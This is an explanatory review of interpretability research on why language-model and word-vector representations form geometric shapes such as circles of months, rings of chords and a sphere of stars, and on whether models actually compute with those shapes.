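In *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings*, Ebrahimzadeh, Bernardes and Stober (2026) changed the symmetry of the training data and observed the effect on the shape of the embeddings. They trained word2vec on chords from Beethoven's piano sonatas and, separately, from Beatles songs. They then made the data exactly symmetric under transposition by transposing every sequence into all twelve keys, and trained again for about the same number of training pairs.

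| Training data | Change in shape after transposing | Fifths found, minor chords |
|---|---|---|
| Beethoven, original keys | 0.464 | 77% |
| Beethoven, all twelve keys | 0.074 | 100% |
| Beatles, original keys | 0.622 | 75% |
| Beatles, all twelve keys | 0.180 | 96% |

The middle column measures how much the arrangement of chords changes when every chord moves by the same interval, with 0 meaning no change. The last column shows how often a chord's two nearest neighbours of the same kind were the chords a fifth above and below it.

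Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues point out that much of the improvement in the middle column is built in. The result in the last column is less obvious, because symmetric data could have produced a different ring. The circle was mostly present even in the original keys, so an approximate symmetry was enough to produce it.

Shuffling the chords within each sequence of the Beethoven data preserved the circle of fifths, whereas shuffling them across the whole collection destroyed most of the tonal structure. The circle therefore depends mainly on which chords appear in the same passage, and much less on their order. Each chord was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so word2vec could not have used the notes that chords share.

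### Chords in a transformer

The theorem covers vectors calculated from counts, so a transformer trained on chords is a separate test. He, Smirnov and Li (2026), in *Modeling Stylistic Co-evolution in Symbolic Music Heritage Collections*, trained a small transformer called ChordBERT to fill in hidden chords. The version they used in their own analysis was trained on 543,845 chord progressions, mostly from popular music. Storan and colleagues fed Bach's chorales into ChordBERT and averaged its third-layer vectors for each triad.

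The major and minor chords again formed two rings in the order of the circle of fifths. The average cosine with the predicted positions was 0.91, compared with 0.29 when the names were shuffled. The researchers picked the third layer because its first two components matched the right irrep especially well, and they estimated the kernel from ChordBERT's own vectors instead of chord counts. The result therefore shows that one layer of the model has the symmetry, but not that co-occurrence predicts the layer's shape.

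### A sphere of stars

Every star lies in some direction from Earth, and these directions form a sphere. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for this sphere inside seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects: the 85 brightest stars, the 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each object's name into 25 prompts, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the residual stream at the last token.

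They then fitted a linear probe to the eight strongest principal components to predict each object's three coordinates on the sphere, training it on the other 187 objects. In six of the seven models, *R*² reached 65 to 85 per cent at the best layers, and the median error fell to between 12° and 21°. A typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, so the predictions were usually in roughly the right part of the sky.

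The result depends heavily on the prompt. With generic prompts such as "X was named after", the eight strongest components contained almost no information about position, and the strongest 32 contained only a little. Berdnikov and Liokumovich started with a wider range of prompts and kept the type that worked best, so the scores reflect favourable conditions.

The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, showed only a weak sphere, but when asked directly for coordinates, it placed over 70 per cent of the objects within 1° of their true positions. A model can evidently give accurate positions without a strong sphere, and the sphere's function in the other six models is unknown.

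A flat star chart has to be cut somewhere, which separates stars that are neighbours in the sky. The researchers found no sign of a cut in the strongest components. This is evidence against a flat chart, which could have produced similar scores because its coordinates correlate with those of the sphere. The researchers also found no consistent relationship with the stars' distances from Earth, which rules out a simple three-dimensional map. They left open whether co-occurrence could explain the sphere.

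### Spherical harmonics

Storan and colleagues took up that question. Here the moves are rotations of the sky, and the symmetry requires the entry for two objects to depend only on the angle between them. Many rotations take one star to another, because we can spin the sky about the second star afterwards. The theorem therefore needs a second version, in which spherical harmonics (waves on a sphere) replace the earlier patterns.

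Spherical harmonics come in degrees. Degree 1 has three patterns, which are simply the coordinates *x*, *y* and *z* of a point on the sphere. Degree 2 has five faster patterns, such as *xy* and *x*² − *y*². In general, degree ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 patterns, all with the same strength:

*c*(ℓ) = ½ ∫ C(*t*) P(*t*) d*t*, from −1 to 1.

Here *t* is the cosine of the angle between two objects, C is the kernel, and P is the Legendre polynomial of degree ℓ, which equals *t* when ℓ = 1 and (3*t*² − 1)/2 when ℓ = 2.

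As an invented example, the kernel C(*t*) = 0.4(1 + *t*)² − 0.1 is 1.5 for objects in the same direction, 0.3 for objects 90° apart and −0.1 for objects on opposite sides of the sky. The formula gives each degree-1 pattern a strength of 0.267 and each degree-2 pattern a strength of 0.053. Once the average is subtracted, the three degree-1 components contain 75 per cent of the variation and form an exact sphere. The other 25 per cent is in the five degree-2 components, which a three-dimensional plot would leave out. These components bend the sphere in extra dimensions, just as the circle of months is bent into a saddle.

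Berdnikov and Liokumovich had released their data, so Storan and colleagues could look for the higher degrees. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the first four components were mostly degree 1 and the next four mostly degree 2, followed by degree 3. The theory predicts three components of degree 1, but the first component in the model also separates stars from constellations, which spreads the sphere over four. Five of the seven models had this order:

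| Model | Variation explained by angle alone | Harmonics in order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 58% | yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | 49% | yes |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 48% | yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 44% | yes |
| Llama 3.3 | 40% | yes |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 24% | borderline |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7% | no |

The middle column gives the results of the averaging test on the Gram matrix of each model's vectors, with pairs of objects grouped by angle. Even in the best model, the objects are further from exact symmetry than the months or the chords, which scored above 80 per cent. In Mistral Large 2, the best-matching directions had an average cosine of 0.92 with the degree-1 harmonics and 0.73 with the degree-2 harmonics, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 for shuffled objects.

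The degree-1 part of the shape is the sphere that the earlier study found, so Storan and colleagues overstate the disagreement when they conclude that the shape is "not a sphere". The higher degrees do add to the earlier finding, but like the horseshoe of years, they could come from anything that makes similarity decrease smoothly with distance. Showing that the sphere comes from word counts requires evidence from text.

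### Star positions in astronomy books

To look for the sphere in text, Storan and colleagues started with 24 public-domain astronomy books. They kept the four in which the correlation between the M* entries for pairs of objects and the cosines of the true angles between them was significantly above zero. These four include *A Field Book of the Stars* (1907) and *Astronomy with an Opera-Glass* (1888). Together they have 131,000 words and mention 39 of the objects often enough to include in the analysis.

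Word vectors calculated from these books matched the objects' true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. For degree 2, the score was 0.39 compared with 0.27, only just above the range that shuffling usually produces.

The choice of books makes this comparison too favourable. The strength of the degree-1 pattern is the average of the kernel times the cosine of the angle, which is almost the same as the correlation used to select the books. Any book that passed was therefore likely to show at least part of the spherical pattern, and the shuffled baseline does not correct for this selection. Choosing the books by genre alone, or selecting them using half of the objects and testing them on the other half, would have been safer.

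The selection does not fully explain the result, however. If no book contained information about positions, about one in 24 would pass at this threshold by chance. Four passed, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.45. Shuffling matched each of these in at most about 1% of tries. Some observing guides do mention objects together when they are close in the sky, presumably because the guides direct the reader from one object to the next.

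Most text does not show this correlation. In the Wikipedia sample text8, which is 130 times as long as the four books together, the correlation was 0.01. Many star names, such as "peacock" and "mimosa", have other meanings there. Even *Astronomy for Young Folks*, which covers the same famous objects month after month, had a slightly negative correlation.

If the model's sphere comes from co-occurrence, it must come from a small part of its training text. Storan and colleagues argue that this is plausible. They simulated counts from a perfectly symmetric text as long as the four books and got cosines mostly between 0.27 and 0.56, so a score of 0.55 is about the best one could expect from so few words. Reaching Mistral's 0.92 would take 32 to 64 times as much text, or roughly four to eight million words about stargazing, and a large model's training data could easily include that much.

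But the simulation assumes the symmetry, so it shows only that the explanation is possible. The models have also learned star coordinates directly, since those that could reason before answering gave most coordinates to within a degree. The sphere could come partly from tables of coordinates, and no experiment has separated their effect from that of the symmetry. The evidence from text is therefore much weaker for stars than for months or chords.

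### Word families without such a symmetry

The theorem applies only if the moves can take any word in the family to any other. It does not cover years or US states, because neither wraps round. For years, the only useful move is to reverse their order, which swaps 1700 with 2020. Reversal explains why each component of the years is either a sine or a cosine, but the wavenumbers had to be derived from the exponential kernel. On a category tree, swaps can turn "bird" into "fish" but never into "animal", so trees needed a separate proof.

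Other word families may lack symmetric co-occurrence counts even when they have the right number of words. The days of the week form a ring of seven, but Saturday and Sunday probably co-occur more than Tuesday and Wednesday because they make up the weekend. Most of the vocabulary, such as emotions, tools or professions, has no obvious symmetry to test for. Storan and colleagues say they chose months, chords and stars because the symmetry was demonstrably there, so their results do not show how common such families are.

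## Whether the explanation carries over to transformers

The theorems describe vectors that a formula computes from a table of word counts. A transformer instead learns to predict the next token, and its vectors pass through many nonlinear layers, so its vectors for the months could form a circle for an unrelated reason.

Karkada and colleagues argue that a network learns how often pairs of words co-occur before it learns anything more complicated, and that its later abilities build on the resulting vectors. If so, the shapes predicted from co-occurrence counts should still be recognisable in a fully trained model. The argument fails if the predicted shapes match the model's poorly, if the network does not learn pairwise statistics first, or if later training or the layers rearrange the vectors.

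### Months, years and states in Gemma

The Gemma 2 2B prompts for years and states, such as "In the year 1776" and "The location of the US state New York", were as short as those for months. Each prompt names only one month, year or state, so the arrangement cannot come from words that co-occur within the prompt.

The months form a circle in calendar order, and the years from 1700 to 2020 form an open, rippled curve. Both look very similar to the curves predicted from Wikipedia counts. But Karkada and colleagues give no score for the match and do not state which layer their main plots show. Wikipedia is also only a stand-in for Gemma's training text.

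They also tested EmbeddingGemma on the states. It is a 308-million-parameter model that turns a whole text into one vector of 768 numbers. In both models, strong patterns vary slowly across the map, much like those in the artificial table built from distances alone.

Other models have similar shapes. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) looked again at the circle of months in Mistral 7B and found that it also rises and falls along the third principal component, as the theory predicts from the twice-a-year wave. They also put the dates "1st January" to "31st December" through a commercial embedding model from OpenAI. The dates formed a loop, and distances along it correlated at 0.97 with calendar distances.

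### Shared digits and two-token names

Some of the structure in Gemma comes from its tokenizer, which splits a year into separate digits. The prompts for 1735, 1835 and 1935 therefore all end in the token "5", where the vector is recorded. Years with the same last digit, or the same last two, have similar vectors. This similarity appears as bright lines parallel to the diagonal of the Gram matrix.

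These lines don't necessarily break translation symmetry. Two years share a last digit exactly when they are a multiple of ten years apart. If sharing a digit raises every inner product by about the same amount, the entry for two years still depends only on the interval between them. The matrix would then remain Toeplitz, but its kernel would have a spike every ten years. Because the tokeniser alone can produce a Toeplitz pattern in Gemma, such a pattern is weaker evidence about language there than in word counts.

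The spikes should hardly affect the main curve. A spike every ten years is the sum of a constant and waves that repeat every 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2 years, while the two waves that form the arch take roughly 300 years or more to repeat. Shared pairs of digits add waves that take up to 100 years to repeat, and these could mix with the ripples.

Tokens matter more for the states. The strongest pattern in Gemma's vectors for the states separates names with two tokens, such as West Virginia, New York and North Dakota, from the others, and is unrelated to geography. Karkada and colleagues left this pattern out and compared the theory with the next strongest ones. That is reasonable, since the theory is about meaning and not spelling, but the theory still fails to predict the largest feature of the arrangement.

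### "May" in context

In Gemma too, the vector for May lies off the circle when the prompt is just the name of the month, and it stays off through all the layers. When the prompt adds context, as in "The month of the year is May", the displacement fades as the vector moves through the network.

Gemma uses the words before "May" to achieve what Storan and colleagues achieved by filtering the verb out of their word counts.

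A theory with one vector per word cannot explain this. One could extend it by giving the month and the verb separate rows in M*. The circle would then follow from the month's row, and the network would only have to determine which row applies. Nobody has shown that transformers do this, and Karkada and colleagues leave the problem open.

### Which statistics models learn first

Karkada and colleagues cite several papers, including Rende et al. (2024) and Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), as evidence that networks learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones. A pairwise statistic involves two words, such as how often "hot" and "dog" appear together. A higher-order statistic involves more than two, such as how much more often "bun" follows "hot dog" than you would expect from either word alone.

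More direct evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models with public copies from many stages of training. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) tested how much these models use word order. They replaced the output of every attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) with an average that depended on which tokens were in the context but not on their order. They did this for the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up about 65 per cent of the text.

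For roughly the first 100 training steps, the replacement did not worsen predictions in models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. The models had already learned a lot by then, typically raising the probability they gave to the correct next token more than twentyfold. From about step 128, the replacement made predictions worse. This effect grew sharply around steps 1,000 to 2,000, when Pythia models develop attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the prompt.

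During the first phase, each head spread its attention almost evenly, so the model was close to averaging the words in its context. Word2vec's task is similar, since it also relates a word to its neighbours without regard to their order. But word2vec uses only pairs of words, whereas a multi-layer perceptron can respond to a combination of three words in any order. The phase also ended after about 0.1 per cent of training, so it can explain the trained model's geometry only if the vectors keep their shape through the rest of training.

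Some of the structure in word vectors emerges slightly later. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked Pythia's unembedding vectors and found that broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, became detectable between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training. This is early, but the models had begun to use word order by then.

The same work gives a reason to doubt some evidence about the order of learning. After 1,000 training steps, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model gave "is" a higher probability than "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When the unembedding vectors from the end of training were applied to the same internal state, "are" had the higher probability. The state already contained the right information, but the unembedding at that step did not yet turn it into the right output. Studies that date learning from a model's outputs,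 as some of the work on word frequencies and word pairs does, may therefore partly measure how fast the unembedding develops. A better test for the months would be to look for their circle in Pythia's internal states at each stage of training.

### From one layer to the next

Even if training starts from pairwise statistics, the layers could rearrange the vectors. Adler and colleagues measured how well co-occurrence predicts what the layers do. For each of 1,000 common tokens, they averaged its vectors at each layer over a large sample of web text. They then tried to predict these averages from the starting vectors, using the model's weights but replacing attention with a fixed table of how strongly each token draws on every other token.

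One version of the table came from the model's measured attention, and another came from counts of how often words appear within five places of each other. A score of 1 means the predicted vectors point in exactly the right directions.

| Table used in place of attention | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.834 | 0.724 |
| None (each token processed alone) | 0.797 | 0.686 |
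| Measured attention with tokens shuffled | 0.672 | 0.616 |

Counts did better than processing each token alone, but the improvement was only about a third as large as with measured attention in GPT-2, and about a quarter as large in Gemma. Counts did much worse in a third model, Qwen3 14B, though the researchers attribute this to numerical instability.

Adler and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence alone cannot give a faithful account of the geometry. Their experiment supports this for the average vectors of common tokens. It is weaker evidence about where the shapes come from, because every version used the trained model's weights, which may themselves reflect co-occurrence. It also did not test whether a particular family of words, such as the months, keeps its shape.

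Nonlinear steps may also cause distortion. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, proved that in very wide networks, two common nonlinear functions make matching directions less parallel. For example, king − queen and man − woman would be less parallel after either function is applied. They found signs of this in Gemma 4, so the parallelograms behind analogies may be less exact in a transformer than in word vectors.

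### A theory of next-token prediction

A theory could also start from next-token prediction itself. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, use a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, meaning everything that comes before the word. The entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 if it never does. Here is an invented example with four contexts:

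| | "Nights are long in" | "The pond thaws in" | "Lambs graze in" | "Fruit ripens in" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| spring | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| summer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| autumn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The theory subtracts each column's average, which turns every 1 into ½ and every 0 into −½. The winter row's inner product is then 1 with itself, 0 with spring and autumn, and −1 with summer. These are the inner products between corners of a square centered at the origin, with the seasons in order around it.

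The word vectors come from this table just as they did from M*. The two patterns in the example are equally strong, so the word vectors form a square too. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also argue, using a simplified loss, that the model learns the strongest patterns first, as word2vec does.

No sentence in the example mentions two seasons, so the square comes entirely from the contexts that the seasons share. Similarly, the months still formed a circle in the word vectors after the month-to-month counts were removed. Next-token prediction can therefore produce the shape even when the words in it never appear together.

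But the theory makes strong assumptions. It requires at least as many dimensions as there are words, whereas Gemma has far fewer. It ignores frequency, so a word that follows a context once counts as much as one that follows it a thousand times. It also treats the vector for each context as a free parameter, although a network has to compute that vector from the words in the context.

This last assumption causes a problem with real text, where most long contexts appear only once, so their columns each contain a single 1. If all the columns were like this, the rows for any two months would have no 1 in common, and January would be no more similar to February than to July. A real network avoids this by giving similar vectors to similar contexts. The theory does not explain how, and word co-occurrence may matter here.

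### Retraining on altered text

The clearest way to test whether text causes a shape is to change the text and train a new model. Fu and colleagues did this for numbers, using transformers with 300 million parameters and 10 billion tokens of web text. The waves in the number vectors appeared despite every change, so the researchers also ran a more demanding test, checking whether a linear probe could tell the last digit of a number from its vector. They scored the probe on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

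| Change to the training text | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77 |
| At most two numbers in each sequence | 53 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45 |
| Numbers exchanged between sequences | 29 |
| Every number drawn at random | about 0 |

The model still learned a good deal about last digits from the surrounding words when each sequence contained at most one number. This resembles the deletion experiment with months, but here the researchers retrained a transformer. The direct counts seem to matter more for numbers than for months, since removing them cut the score for numbers almost in half but barely changed the months' inner products.

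Networks can learn different arrangements from identical co-occurrence counts, so the text was not the only cause. An LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the unaltered text had even stronger waves than the transformer but scored no better than chance. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward as a transformer's residual stream does, improved the LSTM's score. Changing the optimiser, the rule that updates a network's weights, lowered the transformer's score from 85 to 72.

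Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on the names of months. Researchers could delete every passage that names two months, train a transformer on the remaining text and check whether the circle still appears. They could also make January and July co-occur unusually often and check whether their representations move closer together. Without such an experiment, the evidence that word counts cause the circle in transformers is that it resembles the circle predicted from those counts.

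### Distances between concepts

Modell and colleagues start from the concept instead of the text. They treat a concept such as the year as a set of values with distances between them, and assume that the cosine similarity of two vectors falls smoothly with the squared distance *d*² between their values. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so for nearby values it is proportional to *d*², and the distance between the vectors is proportional to *d*. Adding up many small steps shows that the length of the curve between two vectors is proportional to the distance between their values.

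At short range, increasing the gap from one year to two should double the distance according to Modell and colleagues, but with the exponential kernel it doubles only the square of the distance.

Their own results give the kernel some support. For the text embeddings, they had to keep only the first few principal components before the distances behaved as predicted, and they noticed that the discarded components often had clear structure. The co-occurrence theory predicts both, because the discarded components contain the faster waves, which make the path rough until they are removed. Noise could also explain why they had to discard components, but not why those components had structure.

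Their result for years is harder to reconcile with translation symmetry. In GPT-2, the years from 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve in almost perfect order, but more recent years are further apart. GPT-2 was released in 2019, and the spacing fits the logarithm of 2019 minus the year. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. Translation symmetry on the ordinary calendar would make the two decades equally long.

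The co-occurrence account could still be right if the web text GPT-2 was trained on has the same uneven spacing. Wikipedia may cover the past more evenly than the web does. Calculating M* for the years from web text would settle this, and would be a stronger test than checking for a smooth curve, which almost any data would produce. The theory of Modell and colleagues cannot predict the spacing, because it takes the distances between concepts as given.

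### Compression and weight decay

Prieto and colleagues agree that correlations between words shape the vectors, but argue that the way the network is trained does too. Suppose a network has to store 10,000 words. If it gives each word its own direction, with a vector of length 1, the squares of its weights add up to about 10,000. If it keeps only the 200 strongest patterns, the squares add up to about 200. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the second solution. Related words then share directions and end up close together.

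In their autoencoders, words formed clear clusters by meaning with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800. Adding weight decay restored the clusters. If this account is right, a sufficiently wide model trained without weight decay could lose the circle of months even if its training text stayed the same, whereas the simplified word2vec keeps its circle at any width.

Gemma has over 100 tokens for every dimension, so both accounts predict a circle, and finding one doesn't show which account is right. Training a series of models of different widths, with and without weight decay, could distinguish between the two accounts.

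### Graphs, prompts and beliefs

Transformers can also form such shapes from data other than ordinary text. Karkada and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers on graphs, which are sets of items joined by links. The vectors captured the strongest eigenvectors of the graph's adjacency matrix, a table that records which items are linked. This is very close to the co-occurrence account, except that a standard adjacency matrix does not record how often each link is mentioned. If the adjacency matrix is the right table for memorised facts, a model's internal map of a railway should follow the connections between stations, even those that rarely appear in the text.

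A prompt can also create a shape. Core Francisco Park and colleagues gave a language model the random walk over a grid of words, and the grid appeared in the model's vectors. Counts from the training text could not have predicted this, because the layout existed only in the prompt. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate co-occurrence within the prompt and extract its main patterns. That would extend their theory to new material, but it is still a hypothesis.

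Shai and colleagues study what a model should represent after reading a whole sequence. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that does so 10 per cent of the time, and tosses it repeatedly. After a single tail, the probability that it is the coin that favours heads is 10 per cent. After a head and then a tail, it is 50 per cent. A good predictor of the next toss needs this probability, which is called a belief state, so its vector for "tail" must depend on what came before. Shai and colleagues found belief states in the residual streams of transformers, using sequences from simulated processes with hidden states. In some cases, the belief states were arranged as a fractal.

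For single words, belief states and co-occurrence can give the same shape. In the model with a hidden season, the word "January" raises the probability of winter by the same factor that winter raises the frequency of "January". Averaging the product of two words' factors over the year therefore gives the ratio of their actual co-occurrence to the rate expected by chance, as before. So if a model represented only its belief about the season, the months would again lie on a closed loop in calendar order.

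The two accounts differ when the context contains more than one word. After "January" and "beach", the belief about the season is proportional to the product of the two words' factors, but the co-occurrence account only gives each word a fixed vector, with no rule for combining the vectors.

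## What a geometric shape shows about a model

A plot that shows a model's representations of the months in a circle can suggest four different claims about the model, each of which needs its own test. The last concerns a world model, an internal picture of how things in some domain relate that a system can apply to new questions.

| Claim | Test | Support from a shape inherited from word counts |
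|---|---|---|
| The vectors contain the information | Predict it for words left out of the fit | Yes |
| The vectors form this shape | Compare their Gram matrix with shuffled labels | Yes |
| The model computes with the shape | Move a word to another place on the shape and measure the model's answers | None |
| The model has a world model of the subject | Check whether one such move changes all the related answers consistently | Depends on the definition |

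Vectors for the months calculated from Wikipedia counts form a circle, even though nothing uses those vectors to compute. If the circle in a language model has the same cause, a picture of it isn't evidence for or against the third claim.

### Information and shape can come apart

Even the first two claims don't always go together. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examines several ordered quantities in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B, including the size of numbers in ordinary text, measured in powers of ten. A linear probe predicted this size for unseen numbers with an *R*² of 0.54 to 0.69, but the average vectors for the different sizes did not form an orderly curve.

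Brackets gave nearly the opposite result when the quantity was nesting depth, the number of brackets open at a given point. In the middle and later layers, over 90 per cent of the variation between the average vectors for each depth lay along one component, so the averages fell roughly along a line. But the best probes identified the depth at unseen positions only 53 to 57 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for guessing. In Gemma 2 2B, the average vector for depth 0 has a distinct direction, while those for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. The main component may therefore mostly separate text outside brackets from text inside them. The averages also don't show how widely the individual vectors scatter.

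Bassi and Tomar then swapped the vectors' values along the three strongest directions between tokens. The probes lost at least 28 times as much accuracy as they did when the swap used random directions. The researchers note that this shows where the information is but doesn't test whether the model uses it, because they measured the probes' answers and not the model's.

### Moving a day around the circle

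Engels and colleagues did measure the model's answers. They used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations for days and 144 for months:

| Model | Days correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would get about 7 of the day questions and 12 of the month questions right, so GPT-2 does no better than chance. But GPT-2 also has circles of days and months, so a model can evidently have such circles without being able to do calendar arithmetic.

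In the two more capable models, the researchers fitted a probe that maps each day to a point on a circle, using the five strongest components of the vectors at the day's token. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the vector to Thursday's point on the circle. They replaced the rest of the vector, which might still identify the day as Monday, with its average over all the prompts. They ran 294 of these trials for days and 1,584 for months. In the early layers, moving the point changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

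They also tried points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle, as it should if the angle encodes the day.

A probe fitted to the task might find a plane that works only by accident, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a plane they had found in Mistral's layer 8 without fitting a probe to the task. They scored each trial by how strongly the model preferred the original answer to the new one, so a negative score means the change succeeded. When used at layer 6, this plane scored −2.32 and the plane from a probe fitted at layer 8 scored 0.03, so the plane found independently of the task was more robust.

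These experiments support the third claim in a limited form, because later parts of the models use the position on the circle to identify the day or month. They don't show how the models do the addition. A model could rotate the circle by the required number of months, or it could use the angle to look up that August is month 8 and then add ordinary numbers. Moving August to another point would change the answer in both cases.

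### Adding months in base ten

The two methods differ on a question like "what month is six months after August?" Rotation gives February directly, while ordinary addition gives 14, which the model must then convert to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition.

They first looked for where the sum appears. Their method searches for a few directions along which swapping values between two prompts changes the answer in a predicted way. At the last token of the question, such swaps could change the starting month or the number of months to add, up to the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, the swaps could change the sum instead. The circle of months doesn't reliably appear at this token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition.

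The researchers then swapped results between tasks. When they moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as often as it got ordinary month questions right. When they moved the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model answered "14", or sometimes "114". If both answers count as correct, the swap worked in over 60 per cent of these trials, and the model never answered with a month.

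Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they gave different numbers after the swap. A model that had rotated a twelve-month circle could not have distinguished them. The model gets some questions wrong, such as "twenty months after October", where the correct sum is 30. Swaps from questions it got wrong still produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases, so its mistake in those cases comes in converting the sum to a month.

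Llama does use circles for the sum, but their periods suit decimal numbers. They include 2, 5 and 10, and none of them is 12. The angles for sums of 2 and 14 show the difference:

| Sum | Month | Circle of 12 | Circle of 10 | Circle of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | February | 60° | 72° | 144° |
| 14 | February | 60° | 144° | 288° |

Most of this work takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the MLP in layer 18. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86 per cent.

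Engels and colleagues could still be right that models use the circle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the months form a circle at the token that names the starting month, so the model may use that circle to represent the question's input and other circles to do the arithmetic. The two teams also studied different models, and Feucht and colleagues tested only questions that count forwards. They did not work out how Llama converts 14 to February, a step that could involve the circle of months.

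The result weakens one explanation for the circle, which is that training favoured it because it makes calendar arithmetic easy. If that were the reason, we would expect the model to do calendar arithmetic on the circle.

A model's vectors can also form a curve that the model does not use for a given task. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 7B for the larger of two numbers. The vectors for the numbers form a curve when plotted, but changing a vector along one straight direction was enough to change the model's answer. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second and places it along a direction nearly perpendicular to the second number's. The two numbers then act as the coordinates of a point in a plane, and a small set of neurons determines which side of the diagonal the point is on. The researchers could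 change the answer predictably by moving the point within this plane, which takes up two of the vector's 3,584 dimensions. They limit their conclusion to comparison and allow that other tasks may use the curve.

### A curve that a model builds and uses

The best evidence that a model computes with a curve comes from predicting line breaks, a task unrelated to the calendar. When a text has a fixed line width, a model that predicts the next token must predict where the lines break. This depends on how many characters the line already contains, how many fit and how long the next word is. Gurnee and colleagues studied this task in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using prose they wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

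The average vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variation. A linear probe can still predict the count from an early layer with an *R*² of 0.985. Removing the curve's main dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks and had little effect on other tokens. In a line of 42 characters, replacing the average vector for 42 with the one for another count changed whether the model predicted a break.

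A curve lets a model detect the end of a line with one inner product. An attention head sets how much it draws on an earlier token by taking a vector from each position, multiplying each by a matrix of learned weights, and computing the inner product of the results. If the model represented the count *i* and the line width *k* as plain numbers, their product would keep growing along the line, with no peak near its end.

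Now suppose that the count lies on a circle at angle *i*θ and the width at angle *k*θ. The head's weights can rotate the width back by an offset of *m* characters. The inner product is then

cos((*k* − *m* − *i*)θ),

which peaks when *i* = *k* − *m*. With an offset of 5, the peak comes at 55 characters in a line of 60 and at 75 in a line of 80, so the same weights work for every width (as long as the circle is large enough that the counts don't wrap round).

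The real curve is more complicated, but the weights have this effect. Before the rotation, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterward, the directions for a width and a slightly smaller count have a cosine similarity close to 1. Several heads use different offsets, and together their outputs give the number of characters remaining. The model represents this number and the length of the next word in perpendicular subspaces, so a single flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

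The word-count explanation doesn't directly apply to this curve, because "42 characters into the line" is not a word and so has no row in M*. Attention heads in the first two layers build the curve by adding up the lengths of the tokens. So the clearest case of a model computing with a curve uses one that the model builds as it processes the text, whereas the circle of months is already in the word vectors.

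### Features that cover a curve in pieces

Curves are also a problem for sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each of a model's vectors by adding up a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and try to give each one a meaning, such as "warfare" or "French text". This works best if the model represents each concept along a single direction, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis.

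A circle of months doesn't fit that assumption. A feature's activation cannot be negative, so rebuilding the whole circle takes at least three features, for example at 0°, 120° and 240°, and most points on the circle need two of them active at once. With twelve features, one for each month, a single active feature is enough to represent any month. Training favours solutions with few active features, so it tends to produce the set of twelve. A researcher who examines these features one at a time will find one for August and another for September, but will not see that the months form a circle.

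*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible outcomes. In capture, the best outcome, the same small group of features can reconstruct the whole curve. In shattering, each feature covers a different part of the curve. In dilution, many overlapping features are active, and no small group is enough to reconstruct the curve.

The researchers trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and mostly found dilution, meaning that rebuilding a curve took many more features than the curve has dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade. The autoencoders preserved the curve, but only in the joint activity of many features.

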